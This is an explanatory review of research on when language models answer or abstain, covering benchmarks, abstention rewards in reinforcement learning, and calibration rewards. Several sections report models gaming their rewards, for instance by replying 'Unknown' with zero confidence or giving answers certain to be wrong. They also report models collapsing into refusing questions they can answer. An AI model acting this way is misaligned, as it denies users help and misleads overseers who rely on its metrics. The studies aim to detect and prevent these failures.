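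In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the decision whether to answer or abstain depended mainly on a small group of components, typically about 5%. Those that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones. Even on questions where the model eventually abstained, the balance leaned towards answering until about 80% of the way through the layers. The late shift towards abstaining was often too weak to reverse this lean. Amplifying the answer-favouring components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-favouring ones a thousandfold still left many unsupported answers.

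This suggests that some components push the model to answer and others weakly push it to abstain, but one result does not fit. Removing the answer-favouring components turned far more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions. Those components seem to both push the model to answer and help it tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A small network that read only these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models themselves. This suggests that the models hold useful information that their replies do not express. Most of the improvement came from declining fewer answerable questions, where the error rate fell from 32% to 13%. Judging by the averages, unsupported answers to unanswerable questions fell by only about five percentage points.

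### Questions with no answer

Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody could answer from the information given, because a necessary document was missing, the supplied passage did not contain the answer, or the question had no definite answer. A stated threshold should make little difference to such questions, because if no specific answer can be correct, abstaining is the better choice whenever mistakes are penalized. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that such questions also keep accuracy below 100%, however much models improve.

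The best-known test of this ability is AbstentionBench (2025), subtitled *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*. Nguyen and colleagues cite it and two other benchmarks as evidence that even leading models fail to abstain reliably. The models fail on questions that ask about the unknown future, rest on a false premise, or leave out necessary details. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem in those studies.

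The ten smaller models that Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2026 still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The figure ranged from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. For these models, recognising which questions have an answer is a separate problem from applying a threshold, and stating a rule does not solve it.

### How often current models guess

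*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing in the newest commercial systems. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. All but three of the models tested at launch were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. A revised version from October 2026 has 3,000 questions and leaves out earlier ones that had become too easy.

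The test reports a "hallucination rate", which covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis published the first figure below in its November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the others in its late October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it replies.

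| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort with a rate of 4%, so the effort setting may matter a good deal. More reasoning did not make this model abstain more often.

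Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 leads the page at maximum effort, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to λ = 1. The model therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly and left about 9% without a full answer. Its hallucination rate is a little over half, which means that even the model with the best net score guesses more often than not when it lacks the answer.

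The rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 20, for a rate of 50%. If it learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right and still 20 wrong, but its rate rises to 67%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current page, at 8%. A low rate may only reflect frequent abstention, so it has to be read alongside accuracy.

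Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models, and a low hallucination rate makes up another 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Developers who want a high ranking now benefit when their models abstain instead of guessing wrongly, although accuracy still carries twice the weight.

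## Rewarding "I don't know" in training

A developer who can't rely on a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt can instead fix one error penalty λ and use the same score (1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", −λ for a wrong one) as the training reward. A model that maximised this reward perfectly would apply the threshold set by λ to every question. Real training only approaches this in small steps, and the same reward has made some models usefully cautious while making others answer "I don't know" to every question.

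### How three rewards change a model

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a question, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. Most of these algorithms are policy-gradient methods. The "policy" is the model's set of probabilities for its possible replies, and the gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the average reward fastest. The algorithm takes a small step in that direction, collects new replies and repeats.

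A common version compares each reply with the model's other replies to the same question. Suppose λ is 1 and a model gives four replies to one question, two of them wrong and two of them "I don't know". The rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, which average −0.5. The abstentions are above average, so training makes them more probable. On an easier question, the model might answer correctly twice and abstain twice. The average is then +0.5, so training makes the abstentions less probable. If wrong answers and abstentions earned the same reward, as they do in ordinary training, all four replies to the harder question would score the same and training would not favor any of them.

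Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting version. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from their original values. This "KL anchor" is meant to stop the model from learning strange behaviors that raise the reward.

### Errors and abstentions as the penalty rises

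Mohamadi and colleagues introduced their version of this training, Reinforced Hesitation, in November 2025. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. With no error penalty, the model got about 15% of new puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut wrong answers to below 2%. The models trained with these penalties abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

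They then repeated the training with a larger model on competition mathematics and with Qwen3-1.7B on multiple-choice medical questions.

| λ | Threshold | Maths: wrong | Maths: abstained | Maths: correct among answers | Medicine: wrong | Medicine: abstained | Medicine: correct among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 49.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 21.9% | 46.2% | 59.3% |
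| 2 | 0.67 | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 5.2% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | – | 99.6% | – |

In mathematics, a penalty of λ = 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point. Raising λ from 5 to 10 removed about eight correct answers for every error it avoided, which is still worthwhile if an error really warrants a ten-point penalty.

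The models also tended to abstain on harder problems. On the 154 mathematics problems where the λ = 1 model usually abstained, the model trained without a penalty was right 34% of the time, compared with 88% overall. On the problems where the λ = 10 model usually abstained, the model trained without a penalty was right 75% of the time. That is below the 91% threshold, so abstaining was the better choice on average, but a user who could easily check answers would have lost many correct ones.

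Mohamadi and colleagues needed a separate model for each penalty. When they trained a single model with varying penalties written into the prompt, its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

### Why the models said they abstained

Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 of the abstentions on logic puzzles and sorted them by the reason given.

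| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time or effort | 59% | "This is taking too long" |
| Difficulty | 23% | "This is too hard for me" |
| Reasoning reached a dead end | 14% | "This leads to contradiction" |
| Too much computation | 5% | "too many cases to check" |

Most of these reasons have little to do with missing knowledge. Every puzzle contained all the information needed to solve it, and in one case a model followed the same reasoning as a successful solution but gave up one step before the end. When a model cited lack of time, though, it may have been following its instructions, which were to say "I don't know" if it couldn't finish within about 4,000 tokens. The reward also deducted points for running over.

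The model's stated reasons also didn't help distinguish good abstentions from bad ones. They were much the same whether the model had avoided an error or given up on a puzzle that a less cautious model usually solved. Asking again worked better. When the researchers gave the λ = 1 model each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, the share solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The remainder, mostly wrong answers, grew from 3% to 7%. An "I don't know" from this model often meant only that one attempt had failed, so it is a poor sign that a question lies beyond what the model has learned.

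A developer who wants the flag to mean that a question has no answer can reward it only on such questions. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions involving dates, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina during two years when she had no husband. "No Answer" earned a point if the question was labeled unanswerable and nothing otherwise. The training improved detection of unanswerable questions by 20% over fine-tuning on examples alone, but the researchers still found a trade-off between detection and accuracy. Under this reward, a model never gains by abstaining on an answerable question, however little it knows, so the method teaches it to spot flawed questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

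### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the three rewards with λ = 1 on factual questions, where a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. The paper tested this approach on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows average results for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. The two-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

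| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Documents, two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Documents, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

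The two-valued reward eliminated abstention. The three-valued reward cut errors by well over half, and without documents, the model trained with it gave only about one fewer correct answer per 100 questions than the original model. During training, abstentions became more common in groups of replies that contained no correct answer and less common in groups that did, which is what the reward should achieve.

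The results were weaker on the hardest questions. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, a Qwen model given no documents abstained 91% of the time. It got 3.6% of all questions right and 5.3% wrong, so it would have scored slightly better by never answering.

### When abstention takes over

In tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, the λ = 10 medical model abstained on almost everything. That is easy to defend because its threshold for answering was 0.91, and none of the medical models got more than 87% of its answers right.

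On the logic puzzles, the model trained at λ = 20, where the threshold is 0.95, learned to abstain every time and so scored 0, even though a better result was achievable. The model trained at λ = 10 was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered, and would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the λ = 20 rule. But even that model came close to the same failure. About 80 steps into training, it was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles, before the rate fell back to 10% by step 300.

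Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, the three-valued reward pushes a model towards declining every question, including those it can answer, and that the KL anchor does almost nothing to stop this.

### Why the anchor lets go

Suppose a model answers a question with probability *p* and otherwise abstains. An internal number *v* controls this choice through

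$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}.$$

The model answers 50% of the time when *v* is 0, 88% when *v* is 2, and about 0.1% when *v* is −7.

If its answers are right with probability *q*, an answer earns *m* = (1 + λ)*q* − λ points on average. Since abstaining earns nothing, the average reward is *p* × *m*. Raising *v* slightly raises *p* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), so the reward pushes on *v* with strength *p*(1 − *p*)*m*. The slope of the KL penalty turns out to contain the same factor. If *v*₀ is the starting value of *v*, the total push is

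$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\,\big].$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model answers half the time, and shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. The table tracks a hard question with *q* = 0.25 at λ = 4.5, where an answer loses 3.125 points on average. The model initially answers 88% of the time, and β is 0.01.

| Chance of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
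|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.78 | +0.005 |
| 0.1 | −0.28 | +0.004 |
| 0.001 | −0.003 | +0.00009 |
| 0.00001 | −0.00003 | +0.000001 |

The reward's push fades because a model that answers once in a thousand attempts gets feedback on an answer only once in a thousand attempts. The KL penalty, which anchors the model to its starting point, is also limited, even when the model has moved far from that point. For a model that started out answering 88% of the time, the penalty for total abstention is capped at about 2.1, or 0.02 points per question after multiplying by β. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would remove the cap, but standard training doesn't do that.

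So far the model has only learned to abstain on a question it should leave alone. The damage spreads because questions share parameters. Take a mixture of four hard questions (*q* = 0.25) for every easy one (*q* = 0.95). An answer to a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and an answer to an easy one gains 0.725. Any parameter that raises or lowers *v* for all questions together gets an average push of

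$$0.8 \times (-3.125) + 0.2 \times 0.725 = -2.355,$$

so the hard questions drag the easy ones down with them. Once the model has almost stopped answering, the easy questions still push upwards, but *p*(1 − *p*) makes that push tiny as well.

Che and colleagues identify three conditions that the collapse needs:

- Answering everything loses points on average, because the model's overall accuracy is below the threshold.
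- Abstaining is an action that the model takes in place of an answer.
- The questions share a bounded readout, meaning that the same few parameters turn the model's internal signs of confidence into a decision, and the signal they read has a limited range.

In the simplified models studied, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. For instance, if each question had its own setting, the model would learn the right decision for nearly every question.

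The collapse is also easy to miss. In the mixture above, a model that starts by answering 88% of the questions loses about 2.1 points per question. As it stops answering, its average reward rises towards zero, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement. Checking coverage, the share of questions the model answers, would reveal the problem.

An earlier experiment fits the accuracy condition. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions, giving +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for abstaining. IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite model got 47% right before training. After training, it abstained on 78% of questions when abstaining earned 0 and on all of them when it earned 0.3. The thresholds for those two rewards are 50% and 65%, both above the model's initial accuracy. A 4-billion-parameter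 Qwen model started at 67.5%, above both thresholds, and abstained on 16% and 41% of questions respectively. The test had only about 100 questions, but the differences between the two models are too large to be noise.

### How a threshold of 0.82 becomes 0.5

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This keeps the size of training steps steady, but it can erase the penalty the developer chose.

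Suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 0.82. A model that rarely answers gives eight replies to a question, seven abstentions and one answer. If the answer is wrong, the rewards average −0.56, and the answer's reward is 3.94 below that average. Dividing by the standard deviation of 1.49 gives a normalised result of −2.65. If the answer is right, its reward is 0.875 above the average of 0.125, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 gives +2.65.

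A wrong answer therefore counts exactly as much as a right one, whether λ is 2 or 200. The model is in effect training with λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. On a question it gets right 70% of the time, it should abstain under the intended rule, because answering loses 0.65 points on average, but the normalised rule encourages it to answer.

This happens only when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. When answers are more common, the intended penalty again determines whether training pushes the model toward or away from answering. On questions with a success rate between 0.5 and 0.82, the two effects can balance when the model answers roughly once per group, so the number of replies per group determines how often the model answers. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem.

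### Silence on questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. In the training mixture, 80% of the questions were hard, with success rates of 15–35%, and 20% were easy, with rates of at least 90%. The model had to begin every reply with a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering. They used λ = 4.5 and a training algorithm without the normalisation step, so normalisation can't have caused the results.

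On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. Three separate runs gave the same result. When forced to respond, the model was right 94–97% of the time throughout training, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

They then repeated the runs, removing only the reward signal from the hard questions. The median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the silence on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor gradient was below 0.000000001. In a matching run that did not collapse, the reward gradient was 108.

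A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version of the model also collapsed. This model was more cautious from the start, and when given the option to abstain, it initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Within ten steps it had almost stopped answering, and it didn't start again until somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability of answering then returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65 because the model still abstained on many of the easy questions. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts that it can take an extremely long time, and the smaller model never recovered.

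### Always answering, and filtering afterwards

The repair that Che and colleagues propose takes away the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in their experiments is

$$2Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2.$$

The last term, the Brier penalty, discourages the model from reporting more or less confidence than its accuracy warrants. The reward for correctness needs more weight than this penalty, or a model could gain by giving wrong answers on purpose. Once the model is in use, a separate program withholds any answer with confidence below the chosen threshold.

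Because the model always answers, it always gets feedback. If it reports a confidence of 0.9 on questions it gets right a quarter of the time, the reward pushes that confidence down with a strength of 2 × (0.9 − 0.25) = 1.3, and no *p*(1 − *p*) factor weakens the push. The developer can also change the threshold without training a new model.

In a simulation at λ = 4.5, the best possible policy answered 47% of questions. A model trained with the option to abstain answered none, and one trained with confidence reports answered 44%. The table shows the results for the language models. Coverage is the share of easy questions that passed the cut-off of 0.82.

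| Model | Coverage before | Coverage after | Accuracy after | Brier penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (three runs) | 47% | 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (one run) | 42% | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

The smaller model started with 43% accuracy and a Brier penalty of 0.27, so all three measures improved. After training, it still withheld about a fifth of the answers to questions it could reliably get right, and its Brier penalty of 0.22 was not much better than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting a confidence of 0.5.

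The evidence for the repair is also narrow. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, the questions were short and factual, and the researchers designed the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. The confidence reports came from a probe, a small added component that reads a model's internal activity, rather than from the models' own words. Che and colleagues note that confidence stated in words tends to reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right, so stated confidence might work less well. They also did not test refusals in free text, such as an "I don't know" after a page of reasoning.

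A comparison by Mohamadi and colleagues favours training abstention directly. On the competition mathematics problems, they also trained a model to state its confidence and withheld answers whose confidence fell below each threshold. At λ = 10, this method gave 43% correct and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained to abstain gave 63% correct and 2.8% wrong. The gap was much smaller at penalties of 5 and below. But the unpenalised model solved 88% of these problems, so answering everything lost points only at λ = 10, and only slightly. Direct training may well be the better choice as long as the model is accurate enough to avoid the collapse.

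### Squaring the collapse with the successes

Che and colleagues give several reasons why TruthRL reduced errors without making its models stop answering. It used λ = 1, so the normalisation step left the penalty unchanged at 1. Its training questions may also have been easy enough, particularly with documents to consult, that a model answering all of them would gain points on average. Che and colleagues add that a rising reward in other projects does not prove success, because reward also rises when a model collapses.

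The point about normalisation is sound, but the one about accuracy covers only some of the results. On CRAG, one of the four question sets, the Llama model trained on the two-valued reward got 60% of the questions right with documents and 43% without them, which is below the threshold of 0.5. If the training questions were about as hard, accuracy was low enough for the collapse, yet the TruthRL model answered 55% of the CRAG questions. The medical models of Mohamadi and colleagues also kept answering some questions at λ = 2 and λ = 5, with an accuracy far below those thresholds. Low accuracy is necessary for the collapse in this theory but doesn't guarantee it. These models abstained in ordinary text, sometimes after long reasoning, and may have had richer signals for separating easy questions from hard ones than the shared readout in the theory allows.

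### Changing the reward during training

Another way to prevent the collapse is to monitor how often the model abstains and adjust the reward accordingly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method for search agents, models that look things up over several steps before they answer. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small amount for saying it had too little information.

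With a fixed abstention reward of 0.05, the model abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right, even though a guess with a 6% chance of success would have had a higher expected reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "lazy refusal", since declining is much easier than searching. GRPO's normalisation, which they used in training, probably made the problem worse. When a group of replies contains only errors and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation makes a reward difference of 0.05 count as much as a difference of 1.

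The method first measures how often an earlier version of the model, trained without the option to abstain, answers each training question correctly. It raises this success rate to a power between 0 and 1, called the "courage" factor, and subtracts the result from 1 to get the question's abstention reward. With a courage factor of 0.2, a question the model gets right 30% of the time has an abstention reward of 0.21, so answering yields more reward on average. At a success rate of 5%, the abstention reward is 0.45, so abstaining yields more.

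The method then compares the abstention rate in each batch of replies with the rate expected from those success rates. If the model abstains too often, the method lowers the reward for abstaining, to −1 in the extreme case. Abstaining then earns a lower reward than a wrong answer, so training pushes even a model that has nearly stopped answering to start again. If the model abstains too rarely, the method raises the reward for abstaining.

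The table shows averages over three sets of questions that require several searches. Some models started directly from Qwen2.5-7B, while others first learned to search from a stronger model's examples.

| Start | Abstention reward | Correct | Abstained | Correct among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | fixed at 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Direct | fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Direct | adjusted | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
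| After examples | fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| After examples | fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| After examples | adjusted | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

Adjusting the reward prevented the collapse in the models that started without prior examples. Showing models examples first also prevented it, even with a fixed reward four times as large, which suggests that a model is most at risk while it is still bad at the task. Models that had seen examples still did somewhat better with the adjusted reward than with the fixed one, giving more correct answers and making slightly fewer errors when they answered.

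The drawback is that developers no longer set the threshold by choosing a penalty. The threshold depends on the courage factor, which they have to find by trial and error, and it changes with the model's behaviour from batch to batch. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method rewards a model more for abstaining on subjects where it already does badly. Models often know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages, so people who ask about those may get "not enough information" far more often than everyone else.

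## Rewarding stated confidence, and how the reward can be gamed

Che and colleagues propose a fix in which a model always answers and reports its confidence, but the model can still avoid hard questions by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. That confidence report is perfectly accurate, so training will favour such replies if it rewards accurate reports too much relative to correct answers.

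### Adding a point for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they rewarded calibration alone. They took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained to answer questions and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

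Their own method adds a point for a correct answer. With *Y* for correctness (1 or 0) and *c* for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$Y - (Y-c)^2.$$

At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. Damani and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that the answer is right.

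They trained the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages mixed in with irrelevant ones. In two thirds of the training questions, they removed one or both of those two passages so that the model would also train on questions it lacked the information to answer. The table gives the share of correct answers and the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands.

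| Training reward | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: correct | Six other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness alone put almost all its confidence reports between 0.9 and 1. Adding the Brier term fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, though, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that could not both be right.

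Damani and colleagues also trained a model that earned 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told it not to abstain and measured its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31. They argue that such a reward only teaches a model whether its confidence is above or below the threshold for answering. The comparison puts this model at a disadvantage, because it was never trained to state its confidence as a number.

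### Three conditions

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend this work to a much wider family of rewards. They use the term "confidence reward hacking" for answering wrongly or giving up so that a low confidence pays off. In their setting, a correct answer with stated confidence *c* earns *f*(*c*) and a wrong one earns *g*(*c*). A reward resists hacking if it meets three conditions:

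- **Interpretability.** As *c* rises, *f* rises and *g* falls, so confidence pays more when the answer is right and costs more when it is wrong.
- **Proper scoring.** If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is highest when the model states *c* = *p*.
- **Best effort.** The average reward of an honest model rises with *p*, so the model never gains by making itself less likely to be right.

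Tan and colleagues prove that the first condition is redundant, since every reward with proper scoring also meets it. But a reward can make honesty about confidence the best policy and still make it worthwhile to answer badly.

A reward with proper scoring avoids this problem if, at a stated confidence close to zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Otherwise, a model that is unlikely to be right can earn more by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong.

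The rewards that pass are closely related to the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues. Apart from fixed bonuses, each is equivalent to grading the same answer at every confidence threshold and taking a weighted sum of the scores. A model that states a confidence of 0.6 counts as answering at all thresholds below 0.6 and as abstaining at all higher ones.

### Doubling the penalty

It might seem that a developer who cares about calibration should give the Brier penalty more weight. Call the weight *k*, so that a correct answer earns 1 − *k*(1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*kc*². A model that honestly states *c* = *p* then receives on average

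$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second is a penalty that applies even to a perfectly honest model, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and a report of 30% equals neither.

With *k* = 1, which Tan and colleagues call "Brier-1", the average is *p*². With *k* = 2, or "Brier-2", it is *p*(2*p* − 1). Take a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right. Under Brier-2, a correct answer at that confidence earns 0.02 and a wrong one loses 0.18, so the average is

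$$0.3 \times 0.02 - 0.7 \times 0.18 = -0.12.$$

If the model instead replies "Unknown" with a confidence near 0, the grader marks the reply wrong but the penalty is about 0, so giving up scores better than trying. Under Brier-1, an honest attempt scores 0.51 when right and -0.09 when wrong. The average is 0.09, which makes trying the better choice.

| Chance of being right | Honest answer, Brier-1 | Honest answer, Brier-2 | "Unknown", confidence 0 |
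|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

Brier-2 implicitly sets a threshold of 0.5, equivalent to an error penalty of λ = 1, though its designer may not have intended one. A reward is safe if it gives the Brier penalty no more weight than correctness. The reward that Che and colleagues used is well within this limit because it gives the penalty half the weight of correctness.

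The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is more dangerous because its penalty has no upper limit. A correct answer with a stated confidence of 1% loses 4.6 points, far more than the single point it earns for being right. When the two have equal weight ("Log-1"), giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of being right is below about 0.65. Designers can prevent this by reducing the weight of the score and ruling out extremely low confidences. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the model could not state a confidence below about 0.5%, and a weight of 0.19 was small enough to remove the incentive to give up.

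### What a small model did with the loophole

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on their own version of HotpotQA with missing passages. Easy questions kept both useful passages, medium ones kept one, and hard ones kept neither, so the model had to answer the hard ones from what it already knew. The last column gives the Brier penalty across all questions, where lower is better.

| Training reward | Easy: correct | Medium: correct | Hard: correct | Brier penalty |
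|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Brier-1 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic, reduced weight | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Brier-2 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Log-1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Brier score alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Compared with correctness-only training, Brier-2 led the model to give about a sixth fewer correct answers on easy questions and more than half fewer on hard ones. This is consistent with how the reward is calculated, because giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying only when the chance of success is below 0.5, which is more often the case on hard questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

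The last column shows why a developer might miss the problem. The more the model gave up, the better its Brier penalty looked. Brier-2 also beat Brier-1 on calibration error and on how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a developer who relied on these measures would choose the model that had given up. Tan and colleagues add that even overall accuracy may not reveal the hacking if accuracy on other questions improves during training.

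Models do not always give up when the reward gives them an incentive to. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy under Brier-2 fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On BigMath, an easier set, accuracy hardly changed, even on the hardest third of the problems, which the model got right only 32% of the time. Qwen 3 4B, a newer model, gave up less on HotpotQA than the older one. Its accuracy on hard questions was 0.21 with the correctness-only reward, 0.14 with Brier-2 and 0.19 with Brier-1. Tan and colleagues do not know what determines when the hacking appears.

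Damani and colleagues had looked for this hacking earlier. In a toy task, their model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next one, but it could also reply "−1" with zero confidence. With the logarithmic reward, it replied "−1" almost every time, while with the Brier-based reward, it predicted correctly 34% of the time. They saw no hacking on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version got 59.5% right and the Brier version 62.1%.

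Their HotpotQA test may have made exploitation of the loophole hard to see, because every question came with both useful passages, the condition in which Tan and colleagues found the least giving up. But accuracy on the six other sets, some much harder, also stayed close to that of the correctness-only model, so the larger model, with 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, probably did not exploit the loophole much.

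Closing the loophole does not guarantee a good model either, because the three conditions determine which behavior earns the highest reward, and training may not produce that behavior. Training with one reward that meets all three conditions, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, produced only 26% accuracy on DeepMath-103K, compared with 42% for correctness-only training. Brier-1 training also left Qwen 2.5 3B overconfident on the hard HotpotQA questions, where its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 14 percentage points.

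### When giving up is the right reply

The hard HotpotQA questions came without the passages that contained the answer. Many readers would prefer "Unknown" to a guess that is right one time in five, so some of what Tan and colleagues count as hacking resembles a useful warning that information is missing. They leave open whether a model that lacks the information should say so with full confidence or speculate with a confidence near zero. Under Brier-2, the model also lost a tenth of the easy questions, even though it had all the information it needed to answer them.

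Tan and colleagues describe how to deliberately add a threshold for uses where a speculative answer does harm. The developer picks a confidence *a* and subtracts from *f* and *g* the values they have at *a*. Tan and colleagues present *a* as the point below which abstaining is better, but the actual cut-off is higher if an abstention counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, as it did in their experiments. Starting from Brier-1, an honest answer scores (*p* − *a*)² on average and abstaining scores *a*², so answering is better only when *p* is above 2*a*. With *a* set to 0.5, abstaining would score 0.25, while an honest answer with a 90% chance of being right would score 0.16 on average. A cut-off of 0.5 requires setting *a* to 0.25, which gives the same incentives as Brier-2.

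### Vague wording and a lenient grader

All of this assumes that a grader can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is harder when the reply is hedged or vague. If a library opened in 1908, one grader may accept "It seems to date from the early twentieth century" as correct, and another may treat it as a failure to answer. Some tests are similarly lenient, including the one by Eikema and colleagues that accepted any reply containing the right answer.

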